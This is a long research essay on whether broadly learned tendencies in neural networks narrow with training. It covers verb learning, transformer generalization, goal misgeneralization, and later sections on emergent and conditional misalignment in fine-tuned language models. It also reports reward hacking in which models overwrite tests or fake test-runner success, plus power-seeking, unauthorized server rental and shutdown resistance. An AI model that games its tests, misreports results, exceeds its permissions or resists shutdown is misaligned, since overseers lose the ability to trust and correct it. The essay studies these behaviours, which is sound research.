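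After 100 passes through the training set, Kirov and Cotterell's network was right on 99.9% of the regular verbs and 97.6% of the irregular ones. Its accuracy on the irregular verbs as a whole did not follow a U-shape, but its output for individual verbs switched back and forth. It produced "clinged" at pass 5, "clung" at pass 11, "clinged" again at passes 14 and 21, and "clung" from pass 28. It still produced "flied" at pass 62 but had settled on "flew" by pass 70. Testing a single saved copy of a network can therefore be misleading about whether the network has learned an exception, because a slightly later copy may get it wrong again.

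Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, repeated the work with a slightly longer list that included more irregular verbs. Their networks learned the regular verbs quickly, but got only 6.5% of the irregular verbs right after ten passes and about 93% after 100. This change is far larger than any in the records of children's speech.

The difference may come partly from how often a learner meets each verb. The networks saw every verb equally often, whereas children constantly hear irregular verbs such as "go" and "come". A learner that meets an exception very often can learn it before the broad pattern. This would also fit the linear theory, in which a pattern's strength depends on both how often it occurs and how many behaviors it involves. For the same reason, an agent that carries messages every day might never go through a stage of collecting timber on the way.

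### New verbs still take "-ed"

By the end of training, the networks had learned nearly all the exceptions they had been shown, but this barely changed how they handled unfamiliar verbs. Kirov and Cotterell tested their network on irregular verbs held out of training, and it gave most of them regular endings, producing forms such as "throwed". It got a handful right, but three of those were known irregular verbs with a prefix, such as "retell".

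They compared the network with a computer program that learns explicit rules. The program put a regular ending on every verb. On the training verbs, the program was 96.0% accurate and the network 99.8%. On the test verbs, the program was 94.5% accurate and the network 95.1%. Learning the exceptions therefore improved accuracy by almost four points on verbs the network had seen, but by less than one point on new verbs.

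Corkery and colleagues tested their networks on made-up verbs that people had conjugated in an earlier experiment. People gave the regular form most often for all but one of the verbs. The networks also usually preferred the regular form, but they preferred an irregular one for four verbs, about 7%. They seemed to be extending irregular patterns to similar words. For example, one network turned "spling" into "splung", and its internal activity for "spling" was close to its activity for real irregular verbs. Children occasionally do the same, and *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* gives the examples "brang" and "bote". Exceptions thus spread to new cases that share a recognizable cue with them, as the linear theory predicts for the yard tasks with a bell.

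Corkery and colleagues disagreed with Kirov and Cotterell about how well such networks model people. The correlation between a network's answers and people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms, depending on the random initial weights. The networks matched people best after ten passes through the training data, before they had learned most of the real irregular verbs. Further training on the exceptions improved their answers on real verbs but made their answers on invented verbs less like people's. The dispute concerns psychology more than machine learning, since both groups found that their networks learned the exceptions and still usually applied "-ed" to a new verb.

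Psychologists also disagree about how people store the two patterns. Pinker and Prince proposed that people apply a rule to regular verbs and look up irregular ones in memory, so learning "went" does not change the rule. Researchers who favor networks propose that a single system handles both. McClelland and Patterson argue that children learn regular endings gradually, as networks do, whereas rule-based accounts predict a sudden change. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it was unclear who had won the debate. Kirov and Cotterell could not determine whether their own network had developed one path for both kinds of verb or two separate ones. On either account, people keep the "-ed" pattern after learning exceptions and apply it to unfamiliar verbs.

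This is the right outcome in language, because about 96% of the verbs on Kirov and Cotterell's list are regular, which makes "-ed" the best guess for a new verb unless its sound suggests otherwise. The past tense is therefore good evidence that a broad pattern can persist as a default, but it is no evidence that a learner would keep applying the pattern to a new case despite a clear sign that it was wrong.

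### Transformers that lose a general solution

Some transformers gradually stop using a general solution, even on unfamiliar tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a task in which a network has to work out a hidden rule from examples without changing its weights. The rule is a list of eight numbers, t. Each example pairs another list of eight numbers, x, with a result, y. To get y, the experimenters multiply each number in x by the corresponding number in t, add up the products, and add a little random noise. The network sees up to 16 examples in a row and predicts each y from its x and the examples before it.

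During training, every sequence of examples used one of M fixed rules, chosen at random. There are two good ways to solve the task. The general solution, *ridge regression*, fits a rule to the examples, with a slight preference for small numbers in t. It works equally well on rules not used in training. The fitted solution averages the M training rules, weighting each by how well it explains the examples. It is more accurate than ridge regression on the training rules but less accurate on new ones.

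A simpler version shows the difference. Each list holds a single number, so the rule is the slope of a line. Suppose the only slopes in training are 0.5 and 2, and each example has x = 1. The noise has the same variance as in the experiment but happens to be zero in these examples. The two solutions estimate the slope as follows.

| True slope | Examples seen | General solution | Fitted solution |
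|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (in training) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (in training) | 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 (new) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 1 (new) | 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The fitted solution is almost exactly right after one example if the slope is familiar, but more examples of a new slope make it worse because it puts more and more weight on a slope of 0.5. Its weights on the training rules always add up to one, so they can't all fall to zero even when none of those rules is correct.

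Carroll and colleagues trained networks with the number of training rules, M, ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one network with a new rule for every sequence. With very few rules, the networks learned the fitted solution directly. With 362 or more, they learned the general solution and kept it. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached the general solution and then moved to the fitted one. Their errors on new rules fell during the first stage and rose during the second, even though they were still improving on the training rules.

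The networks that learned verbs default to "-ed" for any verb that resembles none of the known exceptions, whereas these networks respond to a new rule with the answer for whichever training rules best match the examples. If an agent generalized as these networks do, its behavior in a new task would depend on which training task seemed most similar. The yard agent might then leave the timber alone in a task that resembled carrying a message and collect it in one that resembled building a bridge. But ridge regression is useful and only slightly inaccurate on the training rules, so its disappearance doesn't show that a habit would disappear the same way if it did great harm in some contexts.

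### Why the general solution comes first

Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between loss, which is the network's average error, and complexity. They borrow the idea from a theory of Bayesian inference, in which each solution becomes more or less probable as data accumulate. After n examples, the theory prefers the solution with the lower value of

n·ℓ + λ·ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's loss and λ its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution with a higher loss can win at first and lose later. If the fitted solution lowers the loss by 0.01 but has a complexity 20 units higher, it takes over after about 20,000 examples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.005 and its complexity is 40 units higher, it takes over after about 91,000. Marty and colleagues' compression account makes a similar prediction, but there a complex rule has a fixed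 extra cost, while here the cost keeps growing slowly with the amount of data.

Training on more rules delays the change for two reasons. The fitted solution becomes more complex because it has to store more rules, and its accuracy advantage shrinks because a large set of random rules covers the possibilities almost as well as the general solution.

To measure complexity, Carroll and colleagues made small changes to a trained network's weights and recorded how much its loss rose. If the loss barely rises, many of the weights could have had other values, so the solution effectively uses fewer of them. For networks that ended with the fitted solution, complexity increased with the number of rules, as expected. It exceeded the complexity of the general solution at about the number of rules where the temporary general stage first appeared. But complexity stopped increasing beyond 32 rules, which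 may mean that the networks only partly learned the fitted solution.

The theory also predicts that every network with a finite number of training rules should eventually leave the general solution. In the experiments, networks with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, may not have trained for long enough, or may have lost some of their ability to learn. Another possibility is that gradient descent doesn't follow the Bayesian theory closely. The researchers compared the networks' outputs and overall complexity, so it remains unknown whether any part of the general solution survived inside the networks that abandoned it.

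### Attention heads that become different

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measured the complexity of each attention head in a small two-layer transformer during training. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier parts of a text the network uses when it processes the current one. The heads all had similar complexity early in training and then diverged, with a characteristic curve for each type of head. The paper describes structure in the training data as a leading explanation for this specialization.

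*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examined a mathematical model in which the data contain one constant signal and another whose sign flips. With more heads, some moved further from the average direction than any did with fewer heads. Extra heads may therefore give a network more capacity to learn distinctions that a single average response would miss.

These results show that parts of a network become different from one another, but not that the network's behavior comes to differ across contexts. Two heads can specialize even if the network never overapplied a habit, and changes within one head can narrow a habit. To connect the two kinds of change, researchers would need to test whether the network stops overapplying a pattern at the same time as its heads diverge.

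### When memorized answers come first

Networks can also learn in the opposite order. In *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a transformer memorizes the answers in its training data long before it learns a rule that works on new examples. The usual demonstration uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues later identified the addition algorithm that such networks use once they generalize.

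Carroll and colleagues point out that their main formula does not explain this order. The memorized and general solutions have equal loss on the training sums, but the general one is simpler, so the formula predicts the general one from the start. They suggest that smaller terms the formula leaves out might explain the delay.

If the yard agent learned in this order, it might begin with a separate habit for each task and only much later start collecting timber in tasks it had never seen. Its training scores might not change when it did, because the separate habits already produced the right behavior in every training task. A researcher who looked only at early copies of the agent would find no broad tendency and might wrongly conclude that none would develop.

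Modular arithmetic has no exceptions, however, so these networks could not overapply the rule they learned. Children learning the past tense come closer to combining the two orders. They use many irregular forms correctly for a long time before they first say something like "comed", presumably because they have memorized those forms. The broad pattern then competes with the forms they already know.

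## What trained agents and language models show

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

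Such agents can also pick up the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The original researchers tested what the agent had learned by giving it levels with an end wall it could pass through. One part of its network chose actions, and another part, the critic, predicted future reward and guided the training of the first. The critic's values were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An agent that planned to reach the position its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall, but this one kept running right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. This looks more like a heuristic for moving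 right than a planned goal.

### How many exceptions an agent needs

The researchers then trained new agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Randomizing the coin's place in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often an agent ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* reported that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere in test levels.

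Another habit was harder to correct. In a maze game, the agent played a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. The researchers then trained a series of new agents, each with a larger region where the cheese could appear. The agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner of a small region brought the mouse close to the cheese anyway, so the habit did little harm.

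These experiments give only limited evidence about narrowing. Like the shield experiment, they compare separate agents after training. Going to the coin is also right in every level, so a CoinRun agent can do without the old habit altogether. The yard agent has a harder task, because it must keep collecting timber in ninety tasks while learning to leave it alone in ten.

The success with 2% of levels was also not guaranteed. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in only 2% of levels, an agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.02 on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves more generally that some agent that fully pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough if the share of levels that expose the wrong goal is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates. The theorem shows only that training could produce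 such an agent. Which agent training finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

The paper proposes to fix this by choosing training levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A program that searched for such levels would give an agent with the wrong goal only levels that expose that goal, which could raise its average loss from 0.02 to as much as 1. In the paper's experiments, existing methods of this kind produced the intended goal more reliably than randomly chosen levels did, though they sometimes failed. The method works only if trainers can build levels that expose the wrong goal and can reward the right behavior in them. For the yard agent, trainers would search for the tasks in which stopping for timber does the most damage.

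### Maze agents with two goals in turn

The CoinRun agents had one kind of training throughout. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what happens to a learned goal when the training goal changes. Their agents moved through small mazes toward an object with a particular color and shape, such as a blue diamond. They earned 1 point for reaching it, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for each earlier step.

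Three colors and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black goal, which brought the total to 108 agents. To measure an agent's preferences, they put two objects in a maze, let the agent run 100 episodes, and counted how often it reached each object first. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that had never been training goals.

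The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent, even though nobody had trained them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three-quarters of an agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than color did, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds mostly went for red. How far a habit spreads, and in which direction, therefore depends partly on which features a network learns easily. Those features can differ between experiments. In a maze experiment from the CoinRun researchers, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

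The first goal still influenced agents after the second stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features found only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents never trained on them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

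### A simple account of the preferences

Brown and Young explain these results with a small model. Each color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the object reaches a target value, then stops. In the full model, some features are learned faster than others, and training on one can affect another. The table shows the simplest case, in which all values start at zero, all features are learned equally fast, and the target is 1.

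| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the blue diamond keeps its full value because training on red crosses never changes the values of blue or diamond. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so only half the usual learning remains. Red and cross share it equally, so cross ends up with half the value it has in the first row. This reduced learning resembles gradient starvation. The training records fit this account. An agent's performance usually dropped when its goal changed and then quickly recovered, but some agents showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

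The full model uses 57 fitted numbers to predict the preferences of 298 agents, including a second group described below. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204. A version that included both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. The first goal therefore mattered mainly because it had been part of training at all. Coming first made a clear difference in some pairs of goals with a shared feature, but accounted for little of the overall variation.

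### Did training penalize the old goal?

The 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis spent their second stage in mazes that contained only the new goal. An agent could value blue diamonds as much as before without losing any reward, because it never saw one during that stage. The first of the five conditions for narrowing was therefore missing. These agents show that a goal can outlast the training that produced it when later training doesn't penalize it, which is a weaker result than showing that a goal persists despite correction.

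Brown and Young trained 190 further agents in wider experiments that included *distractors*, objects that earned nothing. Visiting a distractor had no direct penalty, but every step reduced the agent's score. A detour of five extra steps lost the agent half a point, which was half the goal's value. A distractor that had been the agent's old goal could therefore test narrowing, but Brown and Young report no separate result for that case.

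The equations predict that a penalty for pursuing an old goal will nearly erase it. Take the simplest case again, but with the fitted estimate of how reliably the agents pursue goals, which sets the target value at about 1.43. An agent learns to value blue diamonds at 1.43 and then trains on red crosses with blue diamonds as distractors. By the end of the second stage, the value of a blue diamond has fallen to about 0.03, barely above the value of reaching nothing.

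There are reasons for caution about that figure. The equations treat choosing the distractor as missing the goal, but a real agent could visit the distractor and then the goal. They also give each feature a single value, so they can't represent an agent that pursues blue diamonds in one context and ignores them in another. All the agents used one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each sequence of goals. However, when Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents without distractors, it predicted the agents with distractors about as accurately as it had fitted the whole set.

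### Misbehavior that depends on the prompt

Experiments with language models come closer to testing correction, though they begin with a finished model. *Fine-tuning* trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave dangerous advice, praised Nazis and lied, a result they named *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common remedies remove this behavior or only confine it to certain prompts.

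Their first experiment used recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a later model, GPT-4.1, on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, both in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. The GPT-4o model with 20% fish recipes gave no bad answers to the ordinary questions. It gave bad answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. They sampled 100 answers per question, so each of these rates probably reflects only a few bad answers.

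The separation was less complete in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no bad answers to ordinary questions with any mixture, but its more detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% fish recipes. These answers became more common as the share of poisonous recipes increased. Even with the same training data, then, fine-tuning ties a behavior to its context more tightly in some models than in others.

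In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. They asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. The third experiment used the same two kinds of data in sequence, with insecure code first and up to 10,000 chat examples afterward. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Fine-tuning data | Bad answers, ordinary prompts | Bad answers, prompts that resemble code |
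|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.1% | 0.41% |

In the mixed experiment, the chat examples kept bad answers to ordinary prompts rare even when nine out of ten training examples were insecure code. With the coding instruction, bad answers were common, including on subjects unrelated to programming. The model had learned to distinguish the two kinds of training data, but apparently more by their format than by what the user wanted. Like the gray sky for the yard agent, format is a cue that separates the training examples correctly but misclassifies a new case.

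DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and did so again when the harmful examples were bad security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. Results for individual questions were less regular than the averages. On some questions, GPT-4o gave more bad answers after training on a moderate share of insecure code than after training on a larger one.

### When good examples come afterward

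The last row of the table shows that after 10,000 chat examples, only about one answer in 250 was bad even with the coding instruction. The mixed training had left a rate more than fifty times as high under the same instruction. The remaining rate was still ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, according to Dubiński and colleagues, and the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers. The chat examples presumably seldom looked like the coding prompt, so much of the correction must have spread from ordinary prompts to coding ones, which was a useful overgeneralization.

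The difference between mixing and sequence makes sense if a model keeps, in each context, the behavior that the examples from that context reward. In a mixture, insecure code keeps reinforcing bad behavior in coding until training ends, whereas in the sequence that reinforcement stops before the chat examples begin. The model trained on the mixture therefore resembles an agent that behaves differently in two contexts because its trainers rewarded different things in each, while training in sequence is closer to trying to remove a habit.

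Other attempts to remove misbehavior have been less successful. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models in 2025 that had learned to exploit flaws in realistic coding tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the resulting misbehavior in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. How much misbehavior survives correction evidently depends on the training and on how far the test differs from the correction, so the 0.41% from one experiment is not a general estimate.

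A remedy called *inoculation prompting* tied bad behavior to stranger cues. Trainers add an instruction during fine-tuning that gives a reason for the bad behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues applied this to a dataset that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a special format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the behavior almost disappeared when the instruction was absent, but its rate was close to 100% when the instruction was present. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behavior back at substantial rates, which varied widely between training runs. The models seem to have responded more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

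Training on a model's own answers weakened such cues in some, but not all, of the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When the false answers came from a different model, the same instruction later led to bad answers on 21.6% of unrelated questions. When they came from GPT-4.1 itself, the figure was 11.6%, and instructions with similar wording no longer had any effect. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own behavior, so it might produce weaker cues than ordinary fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test this.

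### Which way the default points

Conditional misalignment only partly resembles the third outcome in the yard, where a habit narrows in training and returns by default. In these experiments, the model usually behaves well on ordinary prompts and misbehaves when a prompt resembles the examples that taught it to. The coding instruction is more like returning Bouton's rats to the first box, whereas a drive would have to appear in the third. The resemblance can be slight, though, as the fishing trip and the roleplaying instructions show, and developers who don't know the bad examples are unlikely to guess the cue.

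Fine-tuning also differs from coarse-first learning because a language model has already learned a great deal about code, criminals and helpful assistants before fine-tuning begins. Dubiński and colleagues describe one interpretation in which fine-tuning on bad examples changes the character that the model presents as an assistant, and the new character behaves badly in many situations. Under that interpretation, the misbehavior is broad because the model already associates one kind of bad act with others, so it would not need to pass through an early stage of failing to tell the contexts apart.

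In the sequential experiment, bad answers became rarer during training as the number of chat examples rose from 100 to 10,000. Dubiński and colleagues tested the models trained on mixed data only after fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether those models misbehaved everywhere at first and then narrowed the behavior, or tied it to code and fish from the beginning.

### Reward hacking that stayed close to home

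*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how trainers measure success, for example by rewriting the tests a program is supposed to pass. It is a plausible starting point for a broad tendency because cheating can raise scores on many tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two language models with public weights, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks whose scoring had such flaws, without telling the models in advance what the flaws were.

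Both models learned to cheat reliably, in many ways. They read the expected answers and printed them, and they overwrote the tests. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, which worked even on tasks meant to require a new trick each time. It often wrote something like "let's cheat" before doing so. The models also cheated more often than before in unfamiliar settings, including a chess task in which they could tamper with the game.

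The cheating did not turn into general misbehavior. The rate of bad answers to questions like those Betley and colleagues had used stayed around 1%, and tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users showed essentially no change. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misbehavior by telling a model during training that reward hacking was evil and forbidden. The model briefly cheated less, then returned to its earlier rate, but wider misbehavior still did not appear. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples produced it.

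Even the cheating generalized less than the researchers had expected. In one unfamiliar maze task, a model could have found the program that calculated its reward by searching the computer's files. It rarely looked, although it exploited the program successfully the few times it found it. In other tasks, the models tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a set of transferable tricks and a slight tendency to use them, but not a general drive to maximize reward. That fits behavior built from context-dependent heuristics.

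They acknowledge that nearly all the training tasks involved software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general tendency. A commenter on their post asked whether they had looked for wider misbehavior using prompts that resembled the training tasks, where conditional misalignment would be most likely to appear. Another claimed that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If that is true, the published results make emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning look more common than it is.

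### Extra processors and other convergent tendencies

Moving right, pursuing blue diamonds and giving bad advice are not convergent tendencies, because they don't help with most goals. One of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests came closer to testing a convergent tendency. They asked a model to speed up a set of long calculations, to see whether it would take more processors than it was supposed to use. The model became more inclined to cheat on this task as its training on other tasks continued, but it mainly cheated by doing the calculations in advance and reusing the results during the timed run.

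This is weak evidence for a drive to gather resources, since the model preferred a method that needed no extra processors, and any it had taken would have served the task it was scored on. Cheating in an unfamiliar task became more common as training went on, whereas a habit that starts broad and then narrows would have become more common there and later less common. But nothing in the training tasks penalized cheating, so the model had no reason to narrow it.

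Brown and Young cite two 2025 papers, by Lynch and colleagues and by Naik and colleagues, in which language models working as agents on harmless tasks sometimes took risky or malicious actions to achieve their goals. These results show that a model can treat a harmful act as a means. To measure a convergent tendency, researchers would also have to vary whether the act is useful while keeping the opportunity the same. A model that resists shutdown only when shutdown would interrupt its work may be reasoning about means and ends, but if it resists just as often after finishing the work, that is better evidence of a drive.

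### Why incidents cannot settle the question

Real incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how the agent was trained, even though they seem to offer more direct evidence than laboratory tests. Suppose a company asks an agent to finish an analysis by noon, and the agent rents twenty extra servers without permission. Its trainers may have rewarded speed and ignored the cost of servers, so that the agent is doing what it was trained to do. They may have penalized unnecessary servers in thousands of tasks without stopping the habit. The agent may have learned to avoid renting servers throughout training, but by relying on a cue that is missing from the company's system. Or renting servers may never have come up in training, and the agent may have thought of it during the task.

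All of these histories lead to the same twenty servers, but they have different implications for narrowing. Only in the second did a habit persist in the contexts where it had been corrected. In the third, the correction did not extend to a new context, and the first and last involve no correction. A transcript of the agent's reasoning might help distinguish a plan from a heuristic, but it would not show which behaviors the agent's trainers had rewarded or penalized.

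Incident reports also usually omit how often agents in similar situations left the servers alone, so rates can't be compared between contexts. And because they describe finished systems, they can't show whether a habit was once broader. Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models with some copies saved during training, though they share the code for their training tasks only on request. Other researchers could use those copies to check whether the models ever tended to cheat on a wide range of tasks and later did so only in coding.

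## The argument about convergent drives, premise by premise

None of the experiments on leaves, verb endings or maze goals followed a convergent tendency from its first appearance in training through to its narrowing. The case for expecting it to narrow therefore extends their results by argument. The argument has five premises:

1. A network learns convergent heuristics early, because they pay off in many tasks.
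2. It overapplies them at first.
3. Training then penalizes the overapplication.
4. The narrowing carries over to unfamiliar contexts.
5. What holds for supervised learning from scratch also holds for reinforcement learning on a pretrained model.

If all five premises are true, a network that starts out gathering resources everywhere will end up gathering them only where they help with its current task.

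If a premise is false, the network doesn't necessarily end up with a drive. If it never learns a broad tendency, or never overapplies it, there is nothing to narrow and the network may behave just as well. But if training doesn't penalize overapplication, the tendency persists everywhere, and if the narrowing doesn't carry over, the tendency comes back by default. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely, independently of the others, would put the chance that all of them are true at about 33%, but could expect good behavior more often than that.

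Alex Turner (TurnTrout) starts from similar premises in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own, that many of those tasks involve seeking power, and that training will repeatedly reinforce the power-seeking that completed them. He concludes that such a system will likely seek power for itself, not only for its user, though a shorter version of his post gives this only "a decent chance". He suggests that chatbots learned to flatter people in the same way, since flattery wins approval in many tasks. His argument has no step in which training corrects the excess, so the disagreement is mostly about the third and fourth premises.

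### Is gathering a single pattern?

An agent might pick up coins in one task, request computing time in another and collect timber in a third. We can call all three "gathering resources", but the network may not represent anything they have in common.

Suppose the ninety tasks in the yard that reward collecting involve nine materials, with ten tasks for each, and each material has its own collecting action. The four common behaviors are still right in all hundred tasks. In the linear theory, when the network has learned only the strongest mode, it predicts each kind of collecting at about 0.1 in every task. When timber was the only material, it predicted collecting at about 0.75 even in the ten exceptions. Collecting something is right in 90% of tasks in both cases, but with nine materials no single action is right often enough to spread.

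However, the actions may overlap, since an agent built on a language model asks for memory, processors and money by writing similar requests. It may also have a concept of resources before it starts training on tasks. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo points out that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, just as nobody would value doing what God wants without believing in a god. "Get more resources" could therefore be a single pattern for a model trained on a great deal of human writing, even if it would be nine unrelated patterns for a network that starts from random weights. This makes the first premise most plausible for pretrained models, but the fifth premise is most doubtful for those models.

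Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals. The writer Gwern replied in a comment that this already seems true and that he would expect it of any flexible, intelligent agent, so confirming the prediction may not reveal much about how the tendency arose. A more direct test would be to train an agent to stop hoarding coins and then check whether it also requests less unnecessary computing time, as it should if the two habits share a pattern.

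### Does the network overapply it?

A heuristic might be tied to the right context from the start. Quintin Pope and Turner developed shard theory as an account of human values, and CHAI illustrates it with a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similarly, a reward for finishing a bridge might strengthen "collect timber at a bridge site" without affecting how the agent carries messages.

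But training can tie a heuristic only to distinctions the network already makes, and a network that started from small random weights makes few early on. CHAI's summary also says that reward *generalizes* the thoughts it strengthens, but doesn't say how far. So shard theory allows a broad early habit but doesn't require one.

The habit may also be broad but weak. One commenter on Turner's post expected an agent to tend to seek too much power because power is so often useful. In Turner's story, an AI tends to reserve slightly more computing power than it needs, and any single purchase could be an innocent mistake. Suppose each job needs 10 hours of computing time and the agent buys 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 hours. An extra hour in one purchase could easily be chance, but over 100 purchases the average has a standard error of only 0.3 hours, so chance would be an unlikely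 explanation for an average excess of one hour. Researchers looking for overapplication should therefore measure how much an agent gathers, not only whether it gathers at all.

### Does training penalize it?

A convergent tendency helps with most goals, so the cases in which it does harm may be few and mild. Gwern compares spare computing power to insurance, which is usually unnecessary but sometimes proves its worth. Suppose renting a spare server lowers an agent's score by 1 point but saves a task worth 50 points whenever the main server fails, which happens in 3% of tasks. Renting the spare gains 0.5 points on average, so training will rightly strengthen the habit, even though the spare goes unused in the other 97%. Those unused rentals don't count as exceptions to the habit's usefulness, because the agent couldn't have known in advance that it wouldn't need the spare.

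A case is a true exception only if there is some sign that the spare will be useless, and even then the agent may lose only the 1-point rental. Training corrects a habit only weakly when the losses are small. If collecting timber lost 0.1 points in the ten exceptions instead of 3, an agent that always collected would earn 1.79 points per task from the habit, and learning every exception would raise this by only 0.01.

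Convergent tendencies have other drawbacks, though. They take time, and people may object to them. Turner imagines an AI that negotiates so aggressively that it ruins business relationships, and another that skims some of its user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. Trainers could punish both behaviors heavily if they noticed them. They could also deliberately discourage waste, for example by charging the agent for every server it rents.

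Penalties based on disapproval are less dependable. Ngo lists stockpiling resources among the values that people consistently disapprove of but often reward by mistake. Suppose reviewers subtract 3 points when they notice unneeded timber, but notice it only one time in ten. The other nine times, they add half a point because a well-stocked site looks professional. Collecting unneeded timber then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 points on average, so training strengthens a habit reviewers dislike.

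Turner adds that an agent gathering power for its user and an agent gathering it for itself may take the same actions. Rewarding those actions could reinforce either motive, whether trainers judge the final result or each step. He suggests basing rewards on the network's internal activity instead, but leaves the details for another post. Tasks in which the user has no use for more power could also help. An agent that gathers power only for its user would stop, while one that gathers it for itself would continue, and trainers could then penalize it. Whether training corrects a convergent tendency therefore depends heavily on which tasks trainers include and what they measure.

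### Does the narrowing carry over?

A habit that an agent has learned to suppress in training can return by default in a new context that lacks the cues the agent learned. This problem came up in the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay by the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis. One commenter pointed out that many different behaviors in unfamiliar situations are consistent with the same behavior in training. To predict which one an agent will show, researchers need to know something about its internal structure or about which patterns networks learn most easily.

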